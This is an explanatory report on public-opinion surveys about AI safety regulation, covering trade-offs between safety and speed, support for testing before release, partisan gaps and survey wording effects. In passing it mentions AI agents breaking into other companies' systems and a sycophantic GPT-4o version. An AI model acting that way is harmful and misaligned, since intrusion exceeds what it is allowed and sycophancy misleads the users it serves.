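In spring 2025, the polling company Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, asked US adults what the government should put first. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted it to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Most respondents (79%) also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

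The wording leaves some doubt about what the 80% wanted. "Maintain" suggests keeping existing rules, so some of them may not have wanted new ones. Others may have cared mainly about data security, which is separate from how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager.

A newer survey question comes closer to describing a minimum standard. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,202 US adults polled from 24 to 27 September 2026 supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". On the pace of development, 30% thought companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. AI agents had recently broken into other companies' systems, which may have made people more cautious than usual.

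In late 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that favours stricter regulation, polled 1,928 UK adults (Parker, 2025, *Great (public) expectations*). Of these, 89% agreed that companies should not roll out AI products and services until they are "proved to be safe, even if this slows things down". Taken literally, this would keep every chatbot off the market, since even the best ones sometimes failed in the comparative tests. Most respondents probably meant something more like reasonable testing.

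People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, which can inflate a figure like 89%. This tendency can't explain the whole result, though, because only 38% of the same respondents agreed that keeping up with other countries was important even if it meant lighter rules.

Other pollsters described the downside of caution differently. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a Harris poll that mentioned delayed breakthroughs, and Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* mentioned slower innovation. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) describes a Fox News poll that contrasted a careful approach with rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), from ITIF, which objects to the states' chatbot laws, reports a British survey that offered a choice between moving responsibly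 but more slowly and moving fast to stay at the frontier.

| Survey | Respondents | Safety or caution | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research | US voters, March 2025 | 62% | 20% |
| Vigers and Lall | US adults, spring 2025 | 80% | 9% |
| Axios | Americans, 2025 | 77% | 23% |
| Balara | US voters, December 2025 | About 80% | About 20% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, September 2026 | 86% | 9% |
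| ITIF | UK, 2024 | 43% | 39% |

The two British results differ widely. Opinion may have changed between 2024 and late 2025, but the wording probably contributed too. The Ada Lovelace Institute's statement included a reason for caution but none for speed, while the survey that ITIF reported included reasons for both.

In the United States, giving respondents a reason to hurry has changed their answers less. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports on a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter regulation even when told that the country might lose its lead to China.

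Surveys about pace alone are weaker evidence because their questions include no trade-off. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that in February 2026, 63% of 5,119 US adults thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a figure of 64% from a September AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults. The two polls can't show whether the public became more or less worried over those seven months, because 16% of the February respondents said they weren't sure, while almost everyone in September gave an opinion. Without the unsure, the February figure would be 75%.

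### Which rules people support

Vigers and Lall report that 97% of US adults thought AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but respondents disagreed about who should write them. In the survey, 54% chose the government, 53% chose companies working together, and some chose both. Only 16% would let each company write its own rules, which is roughly what the White House accord does.

Support for testing before release is lower but still high. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely US voters in June 2026. In its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release and 13% opposed it. Respondents also preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, by 65% to 22%. In Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, only 10% of British adults were confident in voluntary industry guidelines.

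In the institute's highest result, 78% of respondents favored mandatory standards over no regulation. The question described guardrails against extreme risks, such as bioweapons and AI that escapes human control, so the result is weak evidence of support for rules on how chatbots treat their users.

In the Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted each company to test its own. California's law starts with testing by the companies, the least popular option. It later adds outside audits, but support for these could be lower than 72% because the auditors don't have to run any tests.

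Parker reports that 89% of UK adults wanted the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of AI tools found to cause harm. Adam's Law has no recall procedure, so on this point the public may want more than legislators have provided.

The evidence on liability is limited. In the survey ITIF reported, 70% of respondents wanted companies to be legally accountable. That result doesn't help a legislator choose between strict liability and negligence, since companies are accountable under both.

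None of these results covers age checks. Support for protecting children is weak evidence of support for age checks, because a parent may want teenagers kept away from romantic chatbots and still refuse to scan their own face to use one. A useful survey would ask adults whether they would complete a specific type of age check.

### Differences by party, age and chatbot use

Democrats are more worried than Republicans about AI in general, but the parties agree closely on testing. The table combines four surveys, including Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

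| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly (Labow) | 76% | 54% |
| AI needs more regulation (Navigator Research) | 74% | 61% |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (Vigers and Lall) | 88% | 79% |
| Require safety tests before release (AI Policy Institute) | 72% | 72% |
| Require a formal review before release (AI Policy Institute) | 64% | 66% |

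The gap seems to shrink as proposals become more specific. Republicans may object more to the word "regulation" than to a safety test. The surveys used different samples, though, so this pattern is only suggestive.

Younger people's views are harder to interpret. The AI Policy Institute found that only 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and older. Half of the younger group preferred required review to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters. Yet Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years, at 48%, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. Young adults can be excited about a technology they use and still expect it to harm society. They may be less likely to support required review because they doubt that government review would help,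 but these surveys don't show whether that is the reason.

Navigator Research reports support for more regulation even among the heaviest users of AI. A rough calculation from other surveys also suggests that most chatbot users support independent standards. It assumes that 49% of US adults used chatbots in September, as in February, and that all 14% of Quinnipiac's respondents who didn't support the standards were chatbot users. That leaves 35% of adults who used chatbots and supported the standards, or 71% of all users. The true figure is almost certainly higher, because some of the 14% must be people who don't use chatbots.

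### Concern and continued use

The share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, although the question changed slightly. Most adults (63%) thought AI was advancing too quickly. Since 63% and 49% add up to 112%, at least 12% of adults, or about a quarter of chatbot users, both used chatbots and held this view. The real overlap is probably much larger.

People who want a safety rule for everyone and keep using chatbots in the meantime aren't being inconsistent, any more than a driver who wants lower speed limits and still drives to work. Their concern could be shallow, since a person who was really alarmed might be expected to stop using the product or look for a safer one. But giving up ChatGPT wouldn't make OpenAI test it for longer, customers can't easily tell which chatbot is safest, and 38% of employed adults use chatbots at work, where they may have little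 choice.

Continued use suggests that people get something from chatbots that they would miss. Gottfried and colleagues report that 30% of US adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and 5% thought chatbots hurt it. Support for slower releases might be lower in a survey where respondents had to give up some of that benefit.

### How wording, knowledge and sponsors affect the results

Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. The question mentioned no drawback, which makes it very hard to answer no. The questionnaire lists it directly after a question about whether people could use AI to develop weapons or blackmail users, and respondents who had just thought about those dangers would be more likely to want proof of safety.

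Survey answers also depend on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% of voters would ban local data centres if the only other option was data centres with no AI rules. Support fell to 38% when the other option included guardrails. In Australia, Minderoo Foundation's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) found that people liked a balanced approach best, but 69% chose strict rules over minimal ones when the survey removed the balanced option. Most of the American trade-off questions also offered only two sides, so many of the people counted as supporters of strict rules may have wanted something in between.

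Few people know what rules already exist. The same Australian survey found that only 9% had heard of the government's AI Safety Institute. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) found that 68% of US adults called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI in June 2026, but that is their own assessment, and someone can know how to use ChatGPT without knowing whether anyone has to test it. People may see a new rule as unnecessary if they assume the government already checks chatbots, or support almost any rule if they assume it checks nothing.

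Many sponsors have a position on AI safety, including the Future of Life Institute (2025), which found that nearly three-quarters of US adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and Minderoo, which runs a campaign for AI safety. But Gallup and Quinnipiac found at least as much support for safety rules, so sponsors' views can't explain the overall result. Those views may explain some of the differences in support between surveys, since sponsors choose the wording and which results to headline.

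### Surveys that test the cost

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) was a survey of 1,202 US adults by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. Unlike in most surveys, respondents read an argument against regulation. They were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals then before Congress. This is better evidence than answers to a bare yes-or-no question, because the respondents had considered an objection first. However, they came from panels of people who sign up to take surveys, and may differ from everyone else.

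The questions in all these surveys describe the downside in abstract terms, as slower development, later breakthroughs or a lost lead over China, and don't specify a price or a number of weeks. A respondent might accept a three-week wait for a new version of ChatGPT but refuse to wait a year, and both waits would count as slower development.

A simple experiment could separate the two. A pollster could randomly divide 1,200 chatbot users into three groups of 400 and tell each group that a testing rule would delay new versions by a different length of time, such as two weeks, two months or six months. With groups of that size, a difference in support of about seven percentage points would be too large to attribute to chance. The pollster could vary the price in the same way, but varying the delay would be more useful because testing would cost very little per person for a chatbot with a billion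 users.

### Public consent and effective rules

Surveys are good evidence that the American and British publics would accept a minimum standard, at least until they noticed a drawback. That matters to legislators when companies tell them that customers want new features as soon as possible.

Survey respondents can't know whether a particular test would catch a dangerous fault. Users in OpenAI's trial seemed to like the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, so popularity was a poor guide to safety even among people who had tried the product. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% of the UK public would be more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulation, but a weak law might reassure them as much as a strong one.

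Many of the people who want rules also doubt that the government can make them work. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of US adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and about six in ten weren't confident that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry to regulate AI. A law could use that trust by having outside experts run the tests and the government enforce the results.
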